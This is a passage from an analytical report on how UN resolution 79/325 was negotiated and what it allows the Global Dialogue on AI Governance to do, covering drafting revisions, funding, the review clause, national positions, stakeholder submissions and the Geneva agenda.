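CADE's accounts disagree on when the co-facilitators gave up this plan. CADE's summary of revision 1 puts the first Dialogue at ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026, but its *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) gives 2025 as that draft's target. By revision 2, only a side event was planned for September 2025. The first Dialogue would take place alongside the Geneva summit in 2026, and the second alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation in New York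 in 2027. Each would last up to two days.

In revision 3, the co-facilitators made alternation between Geneva and New York the general rule, although the Group of 77 had argued against rotation in March. After the elements paper, they dropped the proposal to combine the Dialogue with existing meetings, which the group had also opposed. The Dialogue is held alongside other UN events but remains separate from them.

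The debate over including companies and civil society began with whether the Dialogue would have separate tracks. The zero draft called the Dialogue "an intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". The International Chamber of Commerce feared this might lead to separate discussions and proposed returning to the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The co-facilitators used that phrase from revision 1 onwards, and the adopted text does not provide for separate tracks.

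Global Partners Digital remained dissatisfied, objecting that revision 2 confined stakeholders to a single plenary segment, whereas revision 1 had provided for multi-stakeholder thematic discussions. This reading seems too pessimistic. Revision 2 no longer described the thematic discussions as "multi-stakeholder", but it still involved "all relevant stakeholders" in the Dialogue as a whole and did not exclude them from those discussions. It left the organisers of each meeting to decide whether to include them. Global Partners Digital also wanted formal links to the UN's human rights office and to the periodic review of each country's human rights record, but the adopted resolution has neither.

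### Money and the review clause

In the zero draft, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" for the Panel and the Dialogue, drawing on ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. By revision 2, it asked him only to provide "appropriate Secretariat support", and to do so "within existing resources and mandate". The text also no longer named the three bodies, although all three later supported the Geneva meeting.

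Every version left the rest of the funding to voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors. The Group of 77 had asked in March for full transparency about funding, and from revision 3 the draft provided for contributions to be made public. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose members were among the potential donors, commented on most of the zero draft but not on the funding paragraph.

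Up to revision 2, the review clause provided that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" in 2027. From revision 3, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on "the continuation" of their terms of reference. The change from "shall" to "may" partly met the position of the Group of 77, which had opposed any review. But a decision on continuation could close the two bodies rather than just make minor repairs. At the adoption meeting, the group still listed "continuity of the mechanisms" among its concerns.

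### From a resolution to "common understandings"

The paragraph on the Dialogue's outcome changed in every draft. The co-facilitators first proposed a Co-Chairs' summary as the only outcome. The Co-Chairs would also pass any suggestions from participants to the Panel, but governments would not have to agree on anything.

Revision 1 was far more ambitious, proposing that whenever the Dialogue met in New York, its Co-Chairs would first hold informal consultations on a declaration on AI governance, which the General Assembly would then adopt. If New York hosted every other meeting, this would have given governments a text of their own every two years.

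Revision 2 replaced this with a single decision "to include a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the high-level review of the Compact. In 2027, governments would still have had to write about AI, but as part of a longer document on digital cooperation, with the Co-Chairs' summaries as background.

Revision 3 strengthened the text again and was the strongest version, because it set both a legal form and a deadline. The President of the Assembly would appoint new co-facilitators to lead consultations on "a Resolution on AI governance to be adopted prior to" the review. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the proposed resolution proved contentious.

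In revision 4, the co-facilitators proposed a compromise in which those in charge of the review would lead "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas". Governments and stakeholders, including companies and civil society groups, would be able to endorse the declaration. The new wording no longer called for a resolution or for adoption by the Assembly, but it replaced the "consultations" of revision 3 with the firmer "negotiations".

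Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández circulated this version on 17 July and placed it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. At least one state probably objected, because the blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, among the negotiating documents, and no further revision would have been needed otherwise. Neither the letters nor the published summaries identify a state that objected.

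Under the adopted paragraph, the second pair of Co-Chairs will consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings". That phrase comes from the middle of revision 4, but the adopted text drops both the declaration that was supposed to contain the understandings and the possibility of stakeholders endorsing it. The Co-Chairs must still take stakeholders' contributions into account. The text also changes "negotiations" back to "consultations". The Assembly never specified what form the understandings should take because delegations had failed to agree on one.

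The Group of 77 had wanted policy recommendations and shared frameworks, and at the adoption meeting it again included "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its demands. Global Partners Digital had urged states to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes", and the International Chamber of Commerce had warned against negotiating text at all. The final wording is closer to what these two organisations wanted. But unlike a government, they could not block the draft by objecting, so some governments must have shared their reluctance, perhaps for quite different reasons.

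### Adoption and the mistaken sponsor

The final draft, A/79/L.118, is dated 18 August. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote eight days later. The UN press record of the meeting mentions "several speakers" but reports only two statements on the AI text, one by Iraq for the Group of 77 and China, and one by Denmark for the European Union. Denmark's delegate said the outcome sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

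Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77, was more guarded. According to the group's transcript, the G77 joined the consensus and called the resolution "balanced and forward-looking", but warned that the group's flexibility should not be "misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". This mixed response is roughly what one would expect from a group that had lost on the Panel's structure and on rotation but had won better language on capacity-building. The press record contains no American statement on the resolution, and the published accounts of the drafting do not describe an American position.

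The UN General Assembly lists the draft resolution, A/79/L.118, as "submitted by the President of the General Assembly". Presidents commonly submit texts that all member states have negotiated together, as they had this one. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* (2025) contradicts the UN record by describing the resolution as "sponsored by the United States and co-sponsored by 123 countries".

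The commentary almost certainly confuses resolution 79/325 with the American-led resolution 78/265 of March 2024, which did have 123 sponsors. This mistake would credit the United States with creating the Dialogue, when the record supports at most that the American delegation let resolution 79/325 pass.

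## What resolution 79/325 allows the Dialogue to do

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 has twelve numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 1 to 3 deal with the Panel, and paragraphs 4 to 12 set out what the Dialogue is for, how it works and who pays for it.

### A development purpose

Under paragraph 4, discussions at the Dialogue should aim to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to "closing the digital divides between and within countries". The goals are 17 objectives, such as ending poverty and hunger, that UN members agreed in 2015 to meet by 2030. The digital divides are gaps in access to the internet, computing power and skills.

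On a literal reading, then, governments meet to make AI useful for development, partly by controlling its dangers. This is an odd starting point for a meeting about governance, and it comes mainly from the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* describes the Compact as "development-oriented and rooted in the 2030 Agenda". Closing digital divides is the first of its five objectives. States labelled most of its commitments with the Sustainable Development Goals they serve, and labelled the promise to start the Dialogue with goal 17, on international partnerships.

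The link to development probably had political reasons too. Most UN members are developing countries, and the Group of 77 had made help for them its central demand. The link also makes the UN's involvement easier to defend, since economic and social cooperation, unlike regulating a technology industry, has been part of its work from the beginning. The European Union did not object. According to the United Nations press record of the adoption, Denmark's delegate told the Assembly on the EU's behalf that the Panel and the Dialogue would build member states' capacity on AI and particularly benefit developing countries.

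That press record also overstates the Dialogue's functions by listing "consensus-building" among them. The word "consensus" does not appear in the resolution, and only paragraph 8 calls for governments to agree on anything.

### The seven themes

Paragraph 4 ends with a list of seven themes, lettered (a) to (g):

- (a) The development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The phrase comes from the title of the American-led resolution of March 2024, and this is the natural place to discuss testing, security and accidents.
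- (b) Capacity gaps, meaning developing countries' lack of AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use them.
- (c) The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI. This is the broadest theme and covers anything from jobs to the languages that AI models handle badly.
- (d) The interoperability of governance approaches, or how different countries' rules, tests and standards can work together without being identical.
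- (e) Respect for human rights, and their protection and promotion.
- (f) Transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, in line with international law.
- (g) Open-source software, open data and open AI models, which their developers release for others to use and adapt.

The co-facilitators expanded theme (b) in June 2025, when the Group of 77 was refusing to support the draft. The group gained less from this than it appears, because almost all the new wording came from the Compact, which every government had accepted nine months earlier.

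The list does not mention any specific danger. A government worried about AI systems escaping human control, or about terrorists using AI to design weapons, would have to raise this under (a) or (f). The list also has no item on AI's environmental impact or the market power of the largest technology companies, although states mention both problems in the Compact. But the word "including" comes before the seven themes, so the Co-Chairs could add either subject without asking the Assembly.

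### Two days a year

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days "in the margins" of existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. Holding it alongside a larger event saves money, and some delegates are already in town. Paragraph 6 names the accompanying events only for 2026 and 2027. The 2028 meeting would return to Geneva, but the Assembly did not say which event it should accompany or who should choose.

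The programme has three fixed parts:

- a plenary meeting for all participants, with a segment for ministers and other senior government representatives
- a presentation of the Panel's annual report
- thematic discussions

The Assembly did not divide up the Dialogue's two days, which is very little time for a meeting of this size. The first two Co-Chairs' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* reserved two and a half hours for government statements. If all 163 delegations that came to Geneva had asked to speak then, each would have had less than a minute. That is probably why the draft invited states to make joint statements as regional groups. Companies and civil society could follow the statements but not speak. The draft also scheduled the thematic discussions two at a time, so a government that sent one person could follow only half of them.

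### What the Co-Chairs control

Paragraph 7 lets the Co-Chairs control the agenda and the record without anyone's approval. The Assembly also set no deadline for the summary, which López and Tammsaar released nine weeks after the Geneva meeting.

The Co-Chairs can also decide matters that the resolution leaves open. The first pair took two steps that are not in resolution 79/325. They grouped the seven themes into four clusters and, according to the United Nations page for the 2026 meeting, invited governments and stakeholders to apply to co-chair the discussions.

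The two ambassadors have a lot of discretion, but only for one Dialogue, and nothing they write binds a government. They also depend on the President of the General Assembly to appoint them, which the Assembly only "invites" the President to do. A President hostile to the Dialogue could delay the appointments, and the resolution names nobody else who could make them.

### Paragraph 8 and the common understandings

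Paragraph 8, which covers the second Dialogue, is the only part of the resolution under which governments are supposed to agree on something. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, Williams and Cha, must hold consultations among governments. They must also take into account contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the paragraph does not prevent them from meeting these contributors.

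The subject is "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The Assembly did not list these areas or give anyone the job of choosing them, so governments must first agree on what they are. The seven themes in paragraph 4 are the obvious candidates, but they cover almost every civilian question about AI, so making all seven priorities would exclude almost nothing.

The Assembly also set no voting rule. Informal consultations at the UN normally proceed by consensus, so any government can hold up a sentence until the Co-Chairs soften or drop it. The paragraph has no provision for failure. The Co-Chairs' duty is to hold consultations aimed at agreement, and they would arguably have fulfilled it even if the consultations produced nothing. The Assembly set no date for the work, which could begin before the New York meeting and continue after it, but would have to finish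 before the high-level review to be useful there.

Any understandings would go to the review "as an input", and also to unspecified "further discussions". Governments at the review could copy the understandings into a new text, mention them or leave them aside. The understandings would carry more weight than the Co-Chairs' Summary, which no government adopts. But the Assembly asked for understandings only once, so unless it decides otherwise, the third Dialogue will produce only a summary.

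### Money and support

Paragraph 10 limits staff support to "existing resources and mandates", so the four bodies in the joint secretariat have to take staff time from their other work. The limit also made the resolution easier to adopt, because a proposal that needs new money must first go before the Assembly's budget committee. Paragraph 9 encourages UN agencies to use ideas from the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity, but only within their own "mandates and resources". An agency that trains regulators might change its courses after a Dialogue, but would have to pay for the changes itself.

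Everything else depends on voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries, which the Assembly singles out in paragraph 11. The Dialogue's main appeal is that everyone can attend, so travel money is a basic need, and the organisers have to raise it again for each meeting.

The resolution requires donors' contributions to be made public but does not specify who publishes them, when, or in how much detail. It also does not stop an AI company from paying for a meeting about its own industry. Candidates for the Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the Dialogue's Co-Chairs and speakers do not have to. In its commentary, the Global Solutions Initiative called conflict-of-interest safeguards and predictable resources "preconditions for trust". The resolution contains no such safeguards for the Dialogue, and voluntary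 funding is rarely predictable.

### The review in paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to decide at the high-level review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, but does not specify what happens if it decides nothing. The better reading is that the Dialogue would continue, because the resolution has no expiry date and paragraph 5 provides for a meeting every year. A government that wanted to close the Dialogue could still argue that continuation requires a positive decision. The Assembly has also acted as if the Panel would outlast the review. It appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 for terms that end in February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

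Even so, a Dialogue that continued by default would be in a weak position, because it would have no named event to accompany in 2028 and no task beyond a yearly summary. Its supporters therefore need a decision too. For instance, they could ask the Assembly to make the common understandings a regular product or to provide a budget.

They will have to compete for attention because the review covers the whole Compact, and AI is one of its five objectives, next to digital divides, the digital economy, online safety and data. Governments will start from a progress report by the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* set 30 June 2026 as the date to begin collecting data for it. The President of the Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027, is to appoint two co-facilitators to consult governments on how the review should work. Resolution 79/325 does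 not connect the co-facilitators with the Dialogue's Co-Chairs. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that governments have since encouraged the review to consider how the Compact fits together with the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process on digital development. They did so in the Assembly's text on the Summit.

### What the resolution leaves out

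The Assembly used the word "requires" only in paragraph 2, for the disclosures that candidates for the Panel must make. It required nothing of governments or companies, and it named the private sector only in paragraph 11, as a possible donor. The Dialogue therefore cannot write rules, inspect a data centre, demand a company's test results or penalise anyone. A delegate can question a company's representative in front of the other delegations, but the company does not have to answer or attend.

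The Dialogue has no permanent office. Between meetings, it consists of two ambassadors and the staff that the joint secretariat can spare. Governments do not have to report whether they followed up on anything they heard, and the General Assembly set no procedure for deciding which companies or organisations may attend.

In February 2026 the American delegate told the Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She was wrong about resolution 79/325, which gives the Dialogue no power to regulate. Her objection is stronger as a prediction, because common understandings could become a reference point for national laws or later negotiations. A government that wants no international rules on AI therefore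 has a reason to object early.

Military AI is the only subject that the Assembly explicitly excluded. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that UN officials repeated the point before the meeting. The exclusion covers "artificial intelligence for military purposes", so the Dialogue can still discuss a general chatbot that an army also uses. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reported that civil society groups asked for the Co-Chairs' Summary to include a ban on AI applications that use lethal force. Such a ban would fall only partly within the Dialogue's remit, because it would cover an armed robot used by police, which the Dialogue can discuss, as well as the same robot used on a battlefield, which it cannot.

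### From a written submission to an Assembly decision

A hypothetical proposal shows how these provisions work together. Suppose that a research institute in Ghana wants governments to tell one another, in a common format, when an AI system causes serious harm. The Advisory Body recommended something close to this in 2024, and states left it out of both the Compact and resolution 79/325. Nothing stops anyone from raising it again. If the institute had started before the Geneva meeting, its proposal would have had to pass through these steps:

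1. Submission, spring 2026. The Co-Chairs asked for written contributions in a letter of 18 March, to which the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) was one response. The portal stayed open until 30 April, according to IISD. As the submission by two digital policy groups, CCG and GNI (2026), shows, the form asked participants to choose among the seven themes and explain their choice in at most 300 words. The institute would have chosen (a) or (d). No government could have blocked the submission, but nobody had a duty to act on it or reply.

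2. Agenda, spring 2026. The Co-Chairs could have kept incident reporting off the list of main topics. That would have made it less prominent, but it could still have come up under the cluster on safe AI, which combines themes (a) and (d).

3. Discussion, July 2026. The institute or a friendly government would have had to sign up to speak, and a moderator could have run out of time. Other governments could not have stopped a delegate from making the suggestion unless it concerned military systems. One delegate did make a similar suggestion. Costa Rica's co-chair of the session on safe AI proposed that countries work on "interoperable incident reporting" and shared terminology before the 2027 Dialogue, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

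4. Summary, September 2026. López and Tammsaar alone decided what to include. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of their summary, lists four areas of convergence, and incident reporting is not one of them. An omission here is a setback but not the end, because Williams and Cha must also take stakeholders' own contributions into account.

5. Common understandings, 2027. This is where the proposal is most likely to die. The institute has no seat in the consultations, so a government has to adopt the idea as its own. Any other government can then object, perhaps because reports would expose weaknesses in its agencies or the trade secrets of its companies. The Co-Chairs would probably offer a weaker sentence, for example one that encourages states to share information voluntarily and "as appropriate".

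6. High-level review, September 2027. The diplomats who draft the review's outcome, if it has one, could leave the sentence out, and any government could object to it under a silence procedure. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, more than ten states broke the silence on the Compact in 2024. Russia then proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, with five co-sponsors, against UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact that same day anyway.

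7. Assembly decision. A single government can force a vote but cannot win it alone. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. To stop a resolution on incident reporting, its opponents would need at least as many votes as its supporters. If the reporting system needed UN staff and money, the bar would be higher, because the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budgetary questions.

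8. Implementation. The resolution would be a recommendation, so each government could decline to report, and it would place no direct duty on companies.

A majority can bypass objections at step 5, because any member state can propose a resolution on incident reporting directly to the Assembly without mentioning the Dialogue. The United States and China both proposed their 2024 AI resolutions directly. The advantage of the Dialogue is that states can use it to find supporters and learn early who will object and why.

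Winning the vote might not achieve much, though. Costa Rica's co-chair told the Geneva session that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. If the United States voted against the system and stayed out of it, more than half of those models would come from a country that sent no reports. Other governments could still usefully describe what went wrong in their own hospitals or courts, but often only a company they could not compel would have the technical explanation.

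## From the New York launch to the Geneva agenda, September 2025–June 2026

A month after the General Assembly created the Dialogue, the President of its new session, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, chaired the launch meeting at UN headquarters in New York. The meeting lasted three hours on the afternoon of 25 September 2025, and its official title was "high-level multi-stakeholder informal meeting". It was informal because governments were not there to adopt anything. Under the concept note that the UN (2025) published beforehand, each speaker had three minutes, or five on behalf of a group of states, before the microphone cut out automatically.

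### What speakers said at the launch

The first 45 minutes were reserved for invited speakers. According to the concept note, Baerbock and Guterres would begin, followed by the prime minister of Spain and the foreign minister of Costa Rica, whose ambassadors had run the negotiations. The prime minister of Bhutan and senior officials from the United Arab Emirates and China would then describe how AI could help developing economies. No American official was among the invited speakers. Governments, UN bodies and outside groups had the next two hours. At three minutes each, there was time for about forty speakers, so most of the 193 member states could not have spoken.

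Baerbock (2025) named three problems in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*: first, a handful of companies control almost half of the world's research and only a few countries host the data centres that AI needs; second, rules are too slow for the technology; and third, AI's demand for energy could worsen the climate crisis. The third problem is missing from the seven themes that the Assembly had just given the Dialogue. She also called the Global Digital Compact the world's first common agreement on governing AI, although UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021 came earlier.

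Guterres made the largest claim of the day when he called the Dialogue "the world's principal venue for collective focus on this transformative technology", as quoted in a UN photo caption. Resolution 79/325 does not give it that rank. By the following April, Digital Watch reported, officials were describing the Dialogue as a complement to existing initiatives rather than a way to centralise them, a description closer to the resolution.

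The governments whose statements are on record were friendly and spoke mostly about their own programmes. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo welcomed the inclusion of outside groups and announced a "Singapore Digital Gateway" to share the country's AI frameworks and training materials (Teo 2025, *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). Japan's Akahori Takeshi recalled that his country had launched the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and promised capacity-building support for 30,000 AI professionals in Africa (Akahori 2025, *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*). Neither speaker proposed what the Dialogue itself should produce.

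Companies are much less visible in the record of the launch. The organisers had planned to intersperse non-governmental speakers among the governments. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions speakers from civil society and "other sectors" but names no company. Industry's views are easier to find in the written submissions of the following spring.

### The United States and China that week

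The Security Council had debated AI the day before the launch. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres called the Panel and the Dialogue "practical tools" and asked governments to use the Dialogue to shape "global norms". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that he and about 200 others had called that week for international "red lines" to prevent unacceptable AI risks.

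Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States and said that Americans "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that he also dismissed "bureaucratic management" as a path to a good future with AI. Axios (2025) quoted the rejection in a story about the launch of the Dialogue, which can give the impression that he spoke there rather than at the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* distinguishes the two meetings and notes that only the Security Council discussed military uses.

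Kratsios did offer an international programme, the export of American technology. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, a commentary by the American think tank CSIS, he wanted American AI to become the global benchmark and offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. He also called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, an "ideological fixation". If the US government doubts this danger and expects American companies to supply the world, it has little to gain from common rules.

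China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke at both meetings. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) records that he told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI. The next day, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, welcomed the Dialogue as a significant step and set out five principles:

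- Sovereign equality, so that every country has a right to develop AI and a say in governing it.
- Respect for international law, including resistance to "the overstretching of the national security concept".
- Multilateralism, with the UN as "the main channel" for AI governance.
- A people-centred approach in which all countries share the benefits.
- Practical action, including help for developing countries.

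Ma named no country in his second principle, but he was almost certainly criticising American restrictions on chips and investment. The real disagreement was over his third principle, that governments should align their rules and technical standards and gradually build "a global AI governance framework". Kratsios's objection to "centralized control" applies much better to this goal than to the Dialogue as the Assembly set it up.

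China was also preparing an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed in July 2025. Ma said he looked forward to the "mutual reinforcement" of that body and the Dialogue. A government that regards the UN as the main channel has no obvious need for a second organisation, but one set up on Chinese initiative could offer training and equipment, which the Dialogue does not have.

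The American position hardened during the preparations for Geneva. In February 2026, the month the United States forced a vote on the Panel's members, Kratsios attended the AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This statement omitted his earlier reference to international bodies asserting control, which leaves less room for a forum limited to discussion.

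### The Co-Chairs and a roadmap from New York University

Baerbock appointed Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as Co-Chairs on 31 October 2025, just over eight months before the Geneva meeting. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to move influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. That interpretation fits El Salvador, but Estonia belongs to the EU and the OECD, and the resolution required one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

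The most detailed public advice they received came from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper funded by Norway, proposed that the first two Dialogues should lead to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework document with six annexes, arranged under three pillars called risks, rewards and rules.

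| Pillar | Proposed outcome | Annex that would deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Shared scientific and safety capacity for the most advanced models | An evaluation framework with common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
| Risks | Safeguards for public information | A declaration on labelling synthetic media, protecting elections and keeping humans responsible |
| Rewards | Fairer access to computing power, data and skills | An access framework with regional hubs, multilingual datasets and a voluntary fund |
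| Rewards | Accountable use of AI by governments | Guidelines on buying, auditing and overseeing AI systems in public administration |
| Rules | Less fragmented regulation | A mechanism with minimum documentation and templates for countries to recognise each other's rules |
| Rules | Clearer roles for international bodies | A paper by the Secretary-General mapping existing bodies and comparing ways to coordinate them |

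The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend the first six agreeing on the pillars and annexes, and the Co-Chairs would secure political support for that outline in Geneva. A year of roundtables, technical briefs from the Panel and written submissions would follow. In the last six months, diplomats would negotiate the text and send it to the General Assembly.

Counted from the Co-Chairs' appointment, the plan's 24 months would end in October 2027, after the second Dialogue and probably after the high-level review. The plan also fit poorly with the resolution. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as non-negotiating, yet their process ends with a "negotiating text", and their declaration on information would contain "enforceable" expectations of technology platforms. They also expect the Panel to define protocols for evaluating AI models, although the Assembly limited it to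 synthesising and analysing existing research.

The paper is more useful as a list of subjects, because governments have to agree on priority areas before the high-level review and the Assembly did not name any. A finance ministry could accept or reject an annex on government purchasing of AI, for instance, much more easily than a subject as broad as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

Camelli and de Mooij were also right to worry that two days of scripted national statements would only repeat known positions. They proposed short interventions on a few specific questions under each pillar, and argued that delegates could speak candidly because nobody was negotiating. That may be optimistic, since the diplomats would be speaking on a public webcast.

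### The questionnaire and who answered it

From January 2026 the Co-Chairs consulted governments and outside groups by theme and by region, online and in person. In March they added a questionnaire, which had eleven substantive questions, as the OECD's response shows. The opening questions were about what would make the first Dialogue a success and which of the resolution's seven themes were most urgent, with respondents choosing up to four. The rest covered gaps in the list of themes, the effects of weak governance, existing initiatives, under-represented groups, the meeting's format and examples of good practice.

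The United Nations counted 1,532 unique submissions from organisations and individuals. Ten of the questions allowed answers of up to 300 words. If every respondent had used the full allowance, the secretariat would have had about 4.6 million words to read in the nine weeks between the deadline and the meeting.

According to the Global Network Initiative, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. The Initiative calls the regional share striking, but it is roughly what equal participation by country would produce, since countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region make up 56% of the UN's members. The share is still a clear change from the AI initiatives that the Advisory Body surveyed in 2024, which most African and Asian governments had not joined.

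The respondents wanted very different meetings. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, asked that industry take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global South Alliance wanted agreed definitions of AI "red lines", uses that governments should treat as unacceptable. This is close to what Bengio had told the Security Council. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries have duties but richer ones owe more. The joint submission by CCG and GNI asked for dedicated funding for capacity-building and mechanisms to hold governments and companies to their commitments.

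CCIA's request was the easiest to meet because the Co-Chairs could arrange the seating and speaking order themselves. Governments would have had to negotiate the other requests, and the Geneva meeting was not meant for negotiation.

### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

The OECD saw the Dialogue's value in bringing discussions already under way to "a wider global audience". In its answers, it said a successful meeting would build a shared understanding of basic terms, drawing on the OECD's existing definitions of "AI system" and "AI incident". It also offered its common framework for reporting AI incidents and its database of more than 2,200 national and regional AI policies. It argued that differing definitions and reporting rules raise costs for developers and can slow the spread of useful systems, particularly among small firms and public bodies.

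The OECD is partly recommending its own products, but the practical case is strong. Governments that want to compare incidents need a common format, and writing a new one would take years. States had dropped incident reporting from the Compact, and the OECD's framework would have let them return to the subject without much drafting. The drawback is political, because most developing countries had no part in writing these definitions, and the Group of 77 had wanted a UN forum so that its members could help write the rules.

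The OECD also politely criticised the agenda, saying that the theme on social, economic and other implications was broad enough to cover most issues. It suggested more focused discussions on topics such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and the balance between the openness of AI models and responsible governance.

The *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes that governments measure an "autonomy gap", the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much the system exercises in use. For example, a hospital might have approval for software that advises doctors, while its staff in practice accept every recommendation. By measuring the gap, a regulator would see that the software has more independence in practice than its approval allows.

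CFG wanted the Co-Chairs' Summary to commit to three mechanisms before the New York meeting in May 2027:

1. An intergovernmental expert group would develop common methods for auditing AI systems.
2. The Dialogue would report to the UN's human rights office, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, which could act under their existing mandates.
3. A public registry would record each country's findings on autonomy gaps.

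It went further in its other answers. Governments would have to file annual reports, developers of the most advanced models would have to submit data on capabilities and autonomy, and a permanent secretariat would replace the rotating chairs. The Dialogue would also report to the UN's disarmament office.

Very little of this fits resolution 79/325, and the Co-Chairs' Summary cannot commit governments to a mechanism. CFG seems to have recognised part of the difficulty, since it suggested using General Assembly resolutions where the great powers would block agreement. Its evidence is also a little uncertain, because it bases the method on its own tracker of the enforcement of EU laws but gives two different lists of the laws the tracker covers. CFG calls for "a single global regulatory text" in one sentence but rejects harmonising every rule in the next, so the first sentence is probably missing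 the word "not".

CFG's simplest and most practical idea is a public list of every commitment that participants make at the Dialogue, with quarterly updates on progress. In May 2026 the UN opened an AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, where governments and organisations could present voluntary initiatives. That covers the list, but the quarterly updates would be harder, because somebody would have to report publicly that a government or company had done nothing.

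### From seven themes to four clusters

The seven themes in paragraph 4 of the resolution were too many for a two-day meeting, so the Co-Chairs combined them into four thematic clusters. The United Nations published their proposal as a draft note on themes and structure:

| Cluster | Themes from paragraph 4 | Slot in the draft timetable |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | First afternoon |
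| Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open models | First afternoon |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) interoperability | Second morning |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight | Second morning |

The questionnaire can have had little influence on this arrangement, which came from governments and the Co-Chairs. The OECD's answers already refer to the draft note, so the Co-Chairs had settled on the clusters before all the submissions were in. The note credits consultations, bilateral discussions and side events, and the United Nations' *FAQ* attributes the clusters to "feedback from Member States". The 1,532 submissions may have influenced the subtopics and guiding questions for each session, which the organisers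 worked out later.

Outside groups did have some influence on the outline earlier. At a press briefing in Geneva in April, according to Digital Watch, Tammsaar said that human rights would run through the whole meeting but that stakeholders had also asked for a separate theme. They had good reason to ask, because a subject meant to run through every session is easy to neglect.

All seven themes formally remained, but the grouping changed how delegates would meet some of them. Open-source AI lost the most, because it appears in none of the four titles and its place under "Bridging AI divides" presents open models mainly as affordable technology for poorer countries. The debate is also about risk, since a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it and users can remove its safeguards. Delegates who wanted to discuss that danger would naturally raise it under safety, on a different day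 and perhaps with different people in the room.

Interoperability now shared a session with safety. The two overlap, because companies don't have to repeat safety tests when countries accept each other's results. But countries also have different rules on privacy, copyright and government purchasing, and a session on safe AI is poorly suited to comparing them.

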